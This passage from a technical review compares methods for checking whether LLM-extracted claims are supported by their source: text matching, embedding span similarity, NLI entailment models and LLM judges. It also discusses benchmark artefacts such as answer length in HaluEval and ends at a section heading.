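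The climate study did test the steps separately. Dropping the judge that checked support lowered the share of correct facts from 98.96% to 94.72%, while dropping the search for the quotation left it at 98.96%. This measure can't show whether the search catches invented quotations, because the model that graded correctness was given only the extracted fact and the evidence that Gemini had returned. If Gemini had invented both, the fact would still count as correct. The grader also marked 82% of the facts that the search removed as correct. Some of these probably were, with evidence garbled from a table, but this grading couldn't distinguish them from inventions.

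The second step can reject good claims if the quotation is too narrow. Acharya and colleagues give the example of a passage that says the land model "is upgraded" to CLM4.0 but doesn't name the climate model it belongs to. The judge rejected the extracted fact, while people who accepted it could tell from the rest of the paper which model was meant. Too little context can also make a judge accept a bad claim, as it would if it saw only "speakers loud". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* requires its judge to confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. A simpler safeguard is to extend every located quotation to the full sentence before the judge sees it.

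### Text matching and span similarity on the same claims

The table below shows the results of applying LangExtract's default rules to the six claims about the battery review. The last column gives the span similarity score, computed with a length tolerance of two tokens and the toy embeddings in which different words are unrelated.

| Claim | Grounded? | LangExtract status | Text located | Toy span score |
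|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lasted nine hours" | yes | exact | the whole claim | 1 |
| "runs for a full working day" | yes, narrowly | not found | none | 0.20 |
| "lasted five hours" | no | lesser | "lasted" | 0.67 |
| "speakers loud" | no | exact | the whole claim | 1 |
| "the reviewer finds the speakers fine" | no | lesser | "the" | 0.53 |
| "bright screen" | no | not found | none | 0 |

A program that accepts only exact matches gets four of the six right. It wrongly rejects the paraphrase about the working day and wrongly accepts "speakers loud", which SemSim's verbatim rule also accepts.

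The two methods differ most on "lasted five hours". An exact search rejects it because one word is wrong. Span similarity scores it as a partial match, and would probably score it higher with real embeddings, which tend to place "five" near "nine". Real embeddings would also raise the score of the working-day claim, which is the main reason to use them. But that score would have to rise a long way before any cutoff could accept the working-day claim and still reject "lasted five hours".

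Embeddings may add little when the extracted text is mostly copied. Sampath and colleagues compared the phrases their models extracted with the phrases people had marked, using both word overlap and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. With the plain prompt on single sentences, the two scores differed by at most 0.04 for every model.

A separate quotation solves more of these cases than either method alone. If the model supports "runs for a full working day" with the sentence about nine hours, the search finds the sentence and a judge can weigh the inference. The same sentence shows that "lasted five hours" is wrong. Quoting the full sentence restores the "not" missing from "speakers loud" and, for the claim about the reviewer, shows that the opinion is the sister's. No relevant quotation exists for "bright screen", so the model has to invent one, which the search catches, or attach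 an unrelated one, which the judge should reject.

Matching the words is enough when the task is only to copy something whose meaning doesn't depend on its context, such as a serial number or the title of a cited paper. It is rarely enough for opinions, because a writer can negate them, qualify them or attribute them to someone else a few words away.

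## Does embedding similarity separate supported from unsupported text?

Two recent studies tested how well embeddings detect false answers and got nearly opposite results on HaluEval, a collection of questions that each come with a correct and a false answer. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) found that a detector set to catch 95% of the false answers also flagged every correct one. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity. The results differ partly because the studies compared different texts and reported different statistics, but the main cause seems to be how HaluEval's false answers were produced.

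### A detector set to catch 95% of false answers

Sinha studied systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. The detector gives each answer three scores, all of which are higher when the answer fits the documents badly:

- The embedding score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the whole answer and any one document.
- The entailment score uses an NLI model to estimate how likely it is that the documents entail each sentence of the answer. It is 1 minus the probability for the least supported sentence.
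- The token score is the share of the answer's content words that have no reasonably similar word in the documents.

The detector averages the three scores and flags an answer if the average reaches a cutoff. Sinha set the cutoff with *conformal prediction*, which gives a statistical guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. With 599 false answers, for example, the cutoff would be the 30th lowest score. A new false answer of the same kind would then have at least a 95% chance of being flagged. The guarantee doesn't cover correct answers, so a detector that flags everything also satisfies it.

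| Test set | False texts | Caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% | 98% |
| HaluEval | false answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% | 47% |
| RAGTruth | outputs of six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 53% |
| WikiBio | biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% | 73% |

The swapped answers are an easy test, much like pairing a claim with a random source. Sinha took them from other questions in the same subject area, but they had little to do with the document.

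The 50% figure for WikiBio is very uncertain because it is based on only about 19 correct biographies. About 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors.

RAGTruth is the most realistic of the four sets because its errors occurred while models were answering questions, summarising documents and describing data. The detector flagged 94.5% of the false texts and 87.7% of the correct ones, not far from the equal rates that random flagging would produce. With only 65 correct texts in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 77.2% to 94.5%, so the detector may have been no better than guessing.

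Sinha also tried other detectors on HaluEval:

| Detector | Caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 47% |
| BGE reranker (a cross-encoder) | 94.9% | 99% | 48% |
| two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% | 80% |

The judge's 7% false positive rate isn't directly comparable with the other rates, because the judge missed a third of the false answers. Sinha therefore estimated the original detector's false positive rate if it also caught only 67% of them. The rate would still be about 78%, so the judge's advantage doesn't come only from catching fewer false answers.

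### Is the limit fundamental?

Sinha concludes that the failure is "a fundamental property of semantic similarity measures" when they are applied to the output of modern chatbots. The judge's result shows that the texts contain enough information to find many of the errors, but it doesn't show that embeddings lack that information. Sinha's own figures suggest another explanation for the failure.

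On HaluEval, embedding similarity flagged correct answers more often than false ones. At a cutoff that caught 90.6% of the false answers, it flagged 99.5% of the correct ones, and at a looser cutoff the figures were 80.6% and 90.2%. This is worse than chance, since a score with no information would flag both at the same rate. Something about the correct answers must have made them look less like their source than many of the false ones did.

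Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, found the same thing more directly by using a small encoder to compute the cosine similarity between each HaluEval answer and its source passage. Treating high similarity as the sign of a false answer gave an AUROC of 0.736, so treating low similarity as the sign, as a grounding check would, gives 0.264. BERTScore also worked best in reverse, with high scores taken as the sign of a false answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.821. Embeddings do distinguish HaluEval's correct answers from its false ones, but not for a reason that would help check a claim.

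### The false answers are longer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took questions and correct answers from an existing dataset and told ChatGPT to write a false answer to each. The prompt asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and allowed it to be about five words longer than the correct one. ChatGPT wrote two candidates per question and chose the more plausible one. For a question about a politician's party, the correct answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

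Sinha calls these hallucinations "real" to distinguish them from the synthetic ones made by swapping answers. But ChatGPT wrote them because the prompt told it to invent something, so they aren't the mistakes it makes when asked for a correct answer.

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, rejected HaluEval as a test set for this reason, citing answer length as an example. The false answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers are shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones.

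A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the false answers with a false positive rate of 10%. Its balanced accuracy would be 92.5%, compared with 80% for GPT-4o-mini, even though it uses neither the question nor the source. Its AUROC would be 0.925, close to Marín's 0.941 for cosine similarity.

Length can also explain why the correct answers look less like the source. In the toy model, a correct one-word answer copied from a 60-word source passage gets a cosine of 1/√60, or 0.13. A false ten-word answer that shares six words with the passage gets 6/√600, or 0.24. The longer answer scores higher only because it contains more of the passage's words.

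Faujdar and Kadvani treated high similarity as suspicious because they expected plausible false answers to overlap more with the source. Their best detector combined this reversed similarity with an NLI model and reached an AUROC of 0.873. Using the same combination on extracted claims would be a mistake, because an exact copy such as "lasted nine hours" would get the most suspicious similarity score possible.

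Another test set has the same problem as HaluEval. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of correct and false answers to questions about financial filings. The false answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0, even though both answers in a pair address the same question from the same source.

Models also tend to write more when they are wrong, so length isn't purely an artefact. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered ordinary questions without being told to invent anything. The length of a single answer predicted errors with an average AUROC between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on the model and prompt. This signal is useful but much weaker than the one in HaluEval, so a detector that relies on length will score far better on HaluEval than in use.

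### Comparing the answer with the question

Marín's cosine score compares the answer with the question, not with the source, so it doesn't measure grounding. A false answer that repeats the question's wording will be close to the question, whatever the documents contain, while a correct one-name answer may be far from it.

An earlier version of Marín's paper contains evidence that this happens in HaluEval. It divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and source. Averaged over five encoders, the ratio was 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for false ones, so the false answers tended to be nearer to the question than to the source. Marín interprets this as a kind of laziness, where the model stays near the question and doesn't engage with the documents. But if false answers are also closer to the source than correct ones, as Faujdar and Kadvani found, their greater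 length and word overlap with both texts would explain the pattern at least as well.

The two studies also report different statistics, which can make the same detector look good or bad. Suppose the scores of correct and false answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would then have a false positive rate of 68% if it had to catch 95% of the false answers. At an AUROC of 0.941, the rate would be 29%. Sinha's 95% target therefore makes any imperfect detector look worse, but it can't explain a false positive rate of 100% at an AUROC of 0.941. A rate that high requires scores that run in the wrong direction, as they do on HaluEval when a detector flags low similarity to the source.

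Some of Marín's other results are *paired win rates*, the share of questions for which the detector ranks the false answer as more suspect than the correct one. Guessing gives 50%. This test is easier than checking an extracted claim, because the detector compares two answers to the same question and doesn't need a cutoff that works across questions. Someone checking an extracted claim has only one version of it to score.

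### False answers written by a person

Marín also suspected that detectors learn how a model writes when told to make things up. To test this, Marín used 212 false answers written by a person. The paired win rate was 69% to 78% on these, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Embeddings still did better than guessing, but much of their apparent success on HaluEval didn't carry over to the human-written answers.

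The form of the answers mattered even more than their authorship. The rate was 56.9% in domains where answers follow a template and 87.8% in domains with declarative answers. We would expect this if similarity depends mostly on the general content of a text, because two answers that follow the same template differ only in the details that fill it.

The human-written answers are a better test than HaluEval, but they come from a single author, whose writing habits may also be easy to detect. The earlier version of the paper used 142 human-written false answers and reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a detector based on the direction from question to answer. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the correct answers, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing human writing from a model's.

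That direction-based detector learns from examples by subtracting each question's embedding from that of its correct answer and averaging the resulting directions. It then checks whether a new answer lies in the average direction from its question. When it learned from HaluEval's question-answering set, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on other questions from the same set, but only 0.47 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its average AUROC over all such transfers between three test sets was 0.50, no better than guessing. A detector that had learned to recognise unsupported answers in general should have kept some of its accuracy.

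### Invented content and wrong details

TruthfulQA is also where plain similarity did worst. Its false answers are common misconceptions, such as the belief that the seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun. In the revised paper, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.365 there and an NLI model 0.311, so both usually ranked a false answer as less suspect than a true one.

This result has limited bearing on grounding, because TruthfulQA tests whether an answer is true, not whether a source supports it. The result does show that a false statement can fit its subject at least as well as a true one.

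Marín distinguishes such errors from invented content that doesn't belong to the subject. The FDIC is the US agency that insures bank deposits. An answer that expands the abbreviation to "Federal Department of Inflation Control" introduces ideas that a correct answer wouldn't contain, so its embedding should move noticeably. An answer that says the FDIC insures deposits up to $500,000, when the limit is $250,000, changes only one number.

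Sinha makes a similar distinction after reading 30 examples each from WikiBio and HaluEval. In the GPT-3 biographies, 73% of the errors were invented facts, such as awards the person never won. In HaluEval, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible but wrong inferences. Sinha infers that embeddings will become less useful as models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. That may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. GPT-3 made its errors in ordinary biographies, whereas ChatGPT was instructed to write deceptive text for HaluEval, so the two sets differ in much more than model quality.

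False texts have the higher published average score on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), though the gap is much smaller on HaluEval. These averages don't support Sinha's description of the scores as running in opposite directions on the two datasets.

Some evidence suggests that similarity measures can detect natural errors too. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) analyses 5,000 answers that a model generated from a network of linked facts. Answers with hallucinations scored 0.60 standard deviations lower on semantic alignment. If the scores are roughly normal, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, which is too weak to act on alone.

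Embedding similarity works worst when a long text contains one wrong detail. The false summaries in HaluEval are mostly faithful, with small factual changes, and Faujdar and Kadvani's similarity score had an AUROC of only 0.528 in detecting them. This was partly because their encoder cut off long documents. Even if an encoder processed the whole text, averaging would make one altered fact among many correct ones hard to detect.

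Marín suggests that wrong details become detectable once the correct source is available, because the detector can then compare the answer with a text that contradicts it. This makes sense for an LLM judge but seems too optimistic for cosine similarity, because a claim with "$500,000" stays close to a source with "$250,000", just as "lasted five hours" stays close to "lasted nine hours".

### From whole answers to extracted claims

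Neither Sinha nor Marín scored spans or tested claims extracted from a text. A span similarity score could behave quite differently, even on HaluEval. In one example from Li and colleagues' prompt, the source passage contains the correct answer, "U.S. Highway 60", and the false answer is "U.S. Highway 70". SemSim's verbatim rule would give the correct answer 1, however long the passage is. The false answer would get 0.67 in the toy model, since two of its three words match. Short answers are at a disadvantage when a detector compares them with the whole passage, and comparing them with a span of similar length removes most of that disadvantage.

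A span score might therefore do very well on HaluEval, but that result would be almost as misleading as Sinha's 100%. It would mainly show that many correct answers are copied from the passage and most false ones aren't. It wouldn't show whether faithful paraphrases also score well.

The difference between invented content and wrong details is more likely to carry over to extraction, because it depends on what embeddings represent and not on the length of the answers. Wrong details may be the more common error in extraction, since the model's input includes the source and the model is unlikely to drift to another topic.

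Before testing a span score on false claims written by a language model, researchers should check how well length alone separates them from supported claims. If character count alone has an AUROC of 0.9, a similar AUROC for the span score is little evidence that it detects support. It helps to make each false claim by changing a supported one as little as possible, for example by one number or name, and to make harmless edits of the same size to the supported claims. Sudjianto and colleagues, whose sentence-level score is closely related to the span score, also measure groundedness with an NLI model, which gives a second result for comparison.

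Sinha proposes using embeddings as a cheap filter and sending only the flagged answers to an LLM judge. With extracted claims, the judge could accept faithful paraphrases that scored too low, such as "runs for a full working day". But "lasted five hours" would pass the filter and never reach the judge. The filter saves money by not sending high-scoring claims to the judge, but wrong details are hardest to find in those claims.

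## How do entailment models judge a claim, and where do they fail?

An NLI model reads the source, called the *premise*, together with the claim, called the *hypothesis*. To check the claim "lasted five hours" against the battery review, a program does the following:

1. It joins the review and the claim into one sequence of tokens, with a marker between them.
2. It runs the model on the whole sequence. Each token's vector can draw on every other token, so the vector for "five" in the claim can depend on "nine" in the review.
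3. A final layer turns the result into three numbers, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
4. The program converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

If the three numbers are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

For illustration, suppose the model returns scores of −1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 3 for contradiction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936, so the claim fails the check.

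Span similarity has no step 2 because it averages each text into one vector before comparing them. Reading the two texts together also lets the comparison depend on which is the source and which is the claim, a distinction cosine similarity can't make.

The simplest grounding score is the probability of entailment. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) subtracts the probability of contradiction from it, so the score runs from −1 to 1. The claim above would get −0.919. The subtraction probably matters little for a grounding check, because contradicted and invented claims should both fail.

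### Splitting a long source

Most NLI training examples are pairs of single sentences, and models trained on them often do badly on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give the example of a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article doesn't support. Given both texts whole, an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran the model on every pair of sentences instead and got these entailment probabilities:

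| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The maximum in each column is the strongest support from any one article sentence. The third summary sentence has a maximum of only 0.04, which correctly marks it as unsupported. SummaC then averages the maxima into a single score for the summary, 0.67. Extracted claims each need their own verdict, so there is no reason to average their scores.

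On six sets of human-labelled news summaries, this method had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 61.3% for an NLI model that read whole documents. A second version replaced the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, and reached 74.4%. Laban and colleagues introduced the second version because a maximum is very sensitive to a single wrong score. For example, if a model wrongly reports entailment for 1% of unrelated sentences, and the errors are independent, an invented claim passes about 3% of the time against a three-sentence review and about 28% of the time against a news article of 33 sentences, the average length in one of the six sets.

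### How large should the pieces be?

Small pieces of the source can leave out context. If a review says "The battery was full when we left. It lasted nine hours", neither sentence alone establishes that the battery lasted nine hours. Large pieces contain the context but also include irrelevant text, which may cause the model to miss the evidence.

Laban and colleagues tested four sizes with two NLI models. One had learned from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten genres of English. The other had also learned from VitaminC, which gives each claim one Wikipedia sentence that supports it and one that doesn't. With the maximum as the rule and summaries split into sentences, the balanced accuracies were:

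| Piece of the document | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| one sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% |

Piece size made a large difference to the first model and almost none to the second. Laban and colleagues recommend single sentences, but the best size seems to depend on the model, since in their own results the second model did marginally best with the whole document.

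AlignScore, a metric from 2023, uses much larger pieces. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk and keeps the highest score. AlignScore's model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and rating sentence similarity.

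Similarity ratings are odd training data for an entailment check. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model, they counted a pair of sentences as faithful if people had rated its similarity at 0.45 or more out of 1, and as a contradiction if the rating was below 0.3. Two sentences on unrelated subjects therefore counted as a contradiction. This does no harm when the program only checks whether a claim passes, but it makes the "contradiction" label hard to interpret.

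FENICE tries several sizes in turn. For each claim extracted from a summary, it works as follows:

1. Score the claim against every source sentence and keep the best match.
2. Replace pronouns and descriptions in that sentence with other names the source uses for the same thing, and score it again. For example, "the 24-years-old player" becomes "Billy Vunipola".
3. If the score is still below 0.8, score the claim against every run of five sentences and against the whole document, and keep the highest result.

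Scirè and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured balanced accuracy on summaries by what were then the strongest summarisation models:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| whole summary sentences against source sentences | 55.9% |
| extracted claims against source sentences | 58.8% |
| with names filled in | 61.5% |
| with longer passages | 71.6% |

Longer passages helped the most by far. They also helped on short stories averaging 664 sentences, where Scirè and colleagues noticed that many claims best matched a paragraph-length passage. FENICE reached 66.2% on these stories and AlignScore 61.3%, so neither was reliable enough to use without human review.

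Subtracting the contradiction probability has less effect in FENICE than Scirè and colleagues suggest. They intended it to penalise claims that conflict with any part of the source, but FENICE keeps only the highest sentence score. If one sentence says the battery lasted nine hours and a later one corrects this to five, the claim "the battery lasted nine hours" still gets a high score from the first sentence. Only a passage that contains both sentences could lower the score, and step 3 never runs when the first score is above 0.8.

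### Choosing the premise by similarity

The evidence for a claim can also be scattered across the source. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) estimated from word overlap that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine several source sentences. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences didn't fit in a five-sentence window. One approach is to find the relevant sentences first and give only those to the NLI model.

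Running that search with embedding similarity takes little compute, but the NLI model can then judge only the text that the search returned. If the search misses the evidence, the correct label for the returned text is "neutral", and the program flags a supported claim. "Runs for a full working day" could easily fail in this way if the review also contained "I use it at work", which looks more similar but isn't about battery life. If the search finds the evidence for 90% of supported claims and the NLI model accepts 90% of those, only 81% of supported claims pass.

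A search can also make a false claim pass, for example by returning the words "speakers loud" without their negation. Giving the entailment model the whole sentence fixes this case, but not one where the correction comes three sentences later.

Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini used the NLI model itself to search. Their method, InFusE, ranks the source sentences by how strongly they entail the summary sentence, or the summary sentence entails them. The second direction helps to find sentences that support only part of it. InFusE then adds sentences to the premise one by one and stops when the probability of "neutral" no longer falls. Averaged over seven summarisation tasks, the AUROCs were:

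| Premise | AUROC |
|---|---|
| whole document, in large chunks | 0.587 |
| best single sentence | 0.638 |
| five sentences | 0.626 |
| as many sentences as needed (InFusE) | 0.658 |

The gains are modest, and the search takes many more runs of the model. A 90-word review needs no search, because the whole text fits in one premise. For longer sources, it is worth checking how many rejections the search caused by running the NLI model on every passage for a sample of the rejected claims.

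### The six claims about the battery review

NLI models are trained mostly on full sentences, so it makes sense to turn fragments such as "speakers loud" into sentences before checking them. The table below shows roughly the verdicts a good NLI model should give with the whole review as the premise, not the output of a particular model. The last column repeats the toy span scores of the original fragments.

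| Claim | Correct label | Expected verdict | Toy span score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery lasted nine hours | entailment | entailment | 1 |
| The battery runs for a full working day | entailment | entailment or neutral | 0.20 |
| The battery lasted five hours | contradiction | contradiction | 0.67 |
| The speakers are loud | contradiction | contradiction, less certainly | 1 |
| The reviewer finds the speakers fine | neutral | neutral, but possibly entailment | 0.53 |
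| The screen is bright | neutral | neutral | 0 |

The clearest improvement is on "lasted five hours", because a model that reads both texts can compare "five" with "nine" directly. It should also do better on "the speakers are loud" if it takes the "not" into account.

The working-day claim is a borderline case, so a cautious model may well answer "neutral".

The sister's opinion is harder to judge than it looks because the review does contain the words "they are fine", inside a clause about what she thinks. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had a similar problem when they extracted facts from sentences such as "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her". The general language models they tried were only about 65% accurate at deciding whether a statement was asserted as true, so they stopped treating such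 nested statements as separate facts. A small NLI model may not do any better.

### The Claimify study

Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison of four extraction methods includes one of the few direct tests of an NLI model on extracted claims. They use the strict, logical definition of entailment. Each method used GPT-4o to extract claims, sentence by sentence, from 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot had written to a wide range of questions.

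Metropolitansky and Larson developed one of the four methods, Claimify, themselves. It first removes opinions and other unverifiable content. It then looks for ambiguous wording and drops the sentence if the context doesn't settle what it means. With GPT-4o, it dropped 3.2% of sentences for this reason. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and puts any added context in square brackets. The other methods, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, also split sentences and add context, but they don't look for ambiguity in this way.

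To decide whether a claim was entailed, a GPT-4o judge read the source sentence, the question and the context that the extraction method had used:

| Method | Context around the sentence | Claims judged | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | three sentences before, one after | 7,420 | 99.2% |
| Claimify | five sentences before, and five after for selecting content | 12,406 | 99.0% |
| SAFE | the whole answer | 22,786 | 96.6% |
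| DnD | the paragraph | 27,717 | 89.1% |

Judging every claim against one sentence would have unfairly penalized SAFE, which can take a name from anywhere in the answer. However, the four percentages are based on different amounts of source text, which makes them harder to compare.

VeriScore's rate is high partly because it extracted claims from only 40% of sentences, although annotators found something verifiable in 63%. The rates also depend on the language model. With Mistral Large instead of GPT-4o, VeriScore's rate fell to 80.2% and Claimify's to 95.4%.

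Metropolitansky and Larson ended up relying on a GPT-4o judge, but they first tried an NLI model, a version of RoBERTa trained on four large collections of labelled pairs. To compare the options, they labelled 80 claims themselves, 20 from each method, without looking at the judge's answers.

| Check | Disagreements with the authors |
|---|---|
| NLI model, source sentence only | 32 of 80 |
| NLI model, with question and context | 12 of 80 |
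| GPT-4o prompt, with question and context | 5 of 80 |

Adding the context removed most of the NLI model's errors. That improvement is too large to be due to chance, so the study is good evidence that an NLI model needs context. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is better when both have the context, because the difference between 12 and 5 might be due to chance, depending on how many claims both checks got wrong, which the paper doesn't report.

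In two of the five errors, GPT-4o wrongly rejected a claim, and at least one of those claims combined details from several parts of the answer. In the other three, it wrongly accepted a claim. One of these called the Curiosity rover NASA's, which is true but wasn't in the text. Another placed the Eiffel Tower's critics at the 1889 World's Fair, when the text said only that some critics disliked the tower. The third applied "these technologies" to a whole list when the phrase referred to one item in it. Three wrong acceptances in 80 is a higher rate than the 1% of Claimify's claims that GPT-4o rejected, so its verdicts aren't accurate enough to show whether Claimify's true entailment rate is 99% or a few points lower.

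### Pronouns and scattered evidence

With only the source sentence as the premise, the NLI model rejected too many good claims. For example, given the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998", it labelled the claim "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998" as "neutral". That label is correct for that premise, because what "it" refers to is clear only from the previous sentence.

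This problem is common with extracted claims because a good extractor replaces pronouns with names, and a sentence-by-sentence check then compares the name in the claim with the pronoun in the source. FENICE's substitution step addresses this, but it depends on another model to work out what each pronoun refers to. Entailment models can also miss pronoun errors. All the methods that Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini examined tended to give a fairly high entailment score to summaries that used a pronoun with the wrong referent, though their study had few such cases.

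Metropolitansky and Larson encountered two new problems when they gave the model more context. The question, context and sentence together often exceeded the model's 512-token limit, so the program had to cut some of the text. The model also struggled with claims that combined several parts of the context. An example would be "battery life dropped from nine hours to four".

*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to split summaries into claims and sort them into those the source states directly and those that require some inference. Two small NLI-type detectors checked the direct claims, and GPT-4o checked the rest by reasoning step by step. Balanced accuracy averaged 74.6% over five datasets, compared with 67.2% when the small detectors checked every claim and 72.6% when GPT-4o did.

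Even if small models can't combine premises, that can't explain all of the drop to 67.2%. One of the two detectors, MiniCheck, averaged 73.5% on the same datasets when used alone. Oomen and colleagues rejected a claim only if both detectors did, so one lenient detector was enough to let an error through.

### Numbers and names

An NLI model can distinguish "nine" from "five" and still misjudge a claim because of its formatting. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a passage saying that the Blue Ridge Mountains reach about 2,000 ft. A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Yet misspelling Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" only lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.97.

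They retrained the model on about a tenth of the data, after removing poor examples and adding claims with altered names and numbers. Some of the added claims changed a number's value ("100" to "101"), and others changed only its form ("100" to "one hundred"). The new model gave "2000 ft" a score of 0.86 and "Mari Louze" a score of 0.44. Its average AUROC over four benchmarks rose from 0.796 to 0.831, but most of that gain came from cleaning the data and starting from a better model. Standardising numbers before a check is easy and probably worth doing with an older model.

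### Negation and shared words

According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), the large NLI datasets contain few negations, and removing one often leaves the label unchanged. A model can therefore do well in training while largely ignoring the word "not".

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports a severe failure on negation. "She bought a guitar" entails "she bought an instrument", but negation reverses the direction, so "she didn't buy an instrument" entails "she didn't buy a guitar". BERT, trained on the photo captions that Bowman and colleagues collected, did very well on examples without negation but had almost zero accuracy on the negated ones, far worse than guessing. The model evidently ignored the "not".

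Other models use negation as a shortcut. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018) tested premises that contain the hypothesis word for word without entailing it, as "my sister believed the salesman was lying" contains "my sister believed the salesman". The models mostly answered "entailment". The examples they got right usually had a negation word in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and removing those words reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A model like this would reject "the speakers are loud" for the wrong reason, and might also reject "my sister thinks the speakers are fine" because the same sentence of the review contains "not".

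These are old models, and the weakness isn't built into the method. *ScoNe* (2023) reports that BERT handled such examples after further training on them. But *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) found that even after extra negation training, a model still chose "entailment" more often when the hypothesis contained no negation, as is the case with an extracted claim that has lost its "not".

Shared words can also mislead entailment models when there is no negation. InFusE gave some unsupported summary sentences scores close to 1, and most of those that Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini inspected differed from the source in only a few words or in word order. Span similarity is also weakest on near copies, so agreement between the two checks is weaker evidence of support for these claims than for others. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) finds that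 small rewordings that keep the meaning can also change an NLI model's verdict.

### Unfamiliar text

Laban and colleagues found that the training data mattered more than the size of the model. The trained version of SummaC, using a large model, had a balanced accuracy on news summaries of 62.4% when that model was trained on photo captions and 73.0% when it was trained on the more varied MNLI. InFusE's AUROC was 0.76 on one group of news summaries, but 0.54 on chemistry papers and 0.52 on meeting transcripts, both close to guessing.

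Tests differ in their kinds of error as well as their subjects. Wang and colleagues also ran SummaC on SummEdits, where GPT-3.5 had introduced errors into otherwise correct summaries from ten fields. Its AUROC averaged 0.596, compared with 0.805 on ordinary news summaries. The kind of error must account for most of the drop, because SummaC scored only 0.611 on the news part of SummEdits. AlignScore did much better, averaging 0.806, but its scores ranged from 0.616 on legislative bills to 0.915 on company earnings calls.

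None of these tests used product reviews. A team checking claims from reviews can't assume the published figures will apply, especially since Frias's entailment model did fairly well on one set of rewritten instructions and little better than guessing on another.

### What the probability means

If a model is *calibrated*, nine in ten claims with an entailment probability of 0.9 are supported. NLI models used as grounding checks generally aren't calibrated. The 0.91 for a summary with an invented sentence and the 0.02 for a missing comma were both high-confidence errors.

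How a program handles long sources shifts the scores further. When Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini used whole documents as premises, most faithful sentences scored close to zero, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have flagged most of them. Taking the maximum of sentence-level probabilities pushes scores up, so the highest of 33 wouldn't be calibrated even if each one were.

For this reason, Laban and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each dataset, using labelled examples set aside for this, and Scirè and colleagues did the same for each part of their main benchmark. Their accuracy figures therefore depend on already having labelled claims of the same kind. There is no reason to expect a cutoff chosen on news summaries split into pieces of one size to work for reviews, or for the same summaries split differently.

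## What do LLM judges and other hallucination detectors add?

An LLM judge is given the source, the claim and a question about how they relate. It answers in words, so no one has to tune a cutoff for each dataset. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) notes this tuning as a drawback of entailment classifiers. A judge can also follow written rules for borderline cases, such as claims that depend on arithmetic.

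### What the prompt asks for

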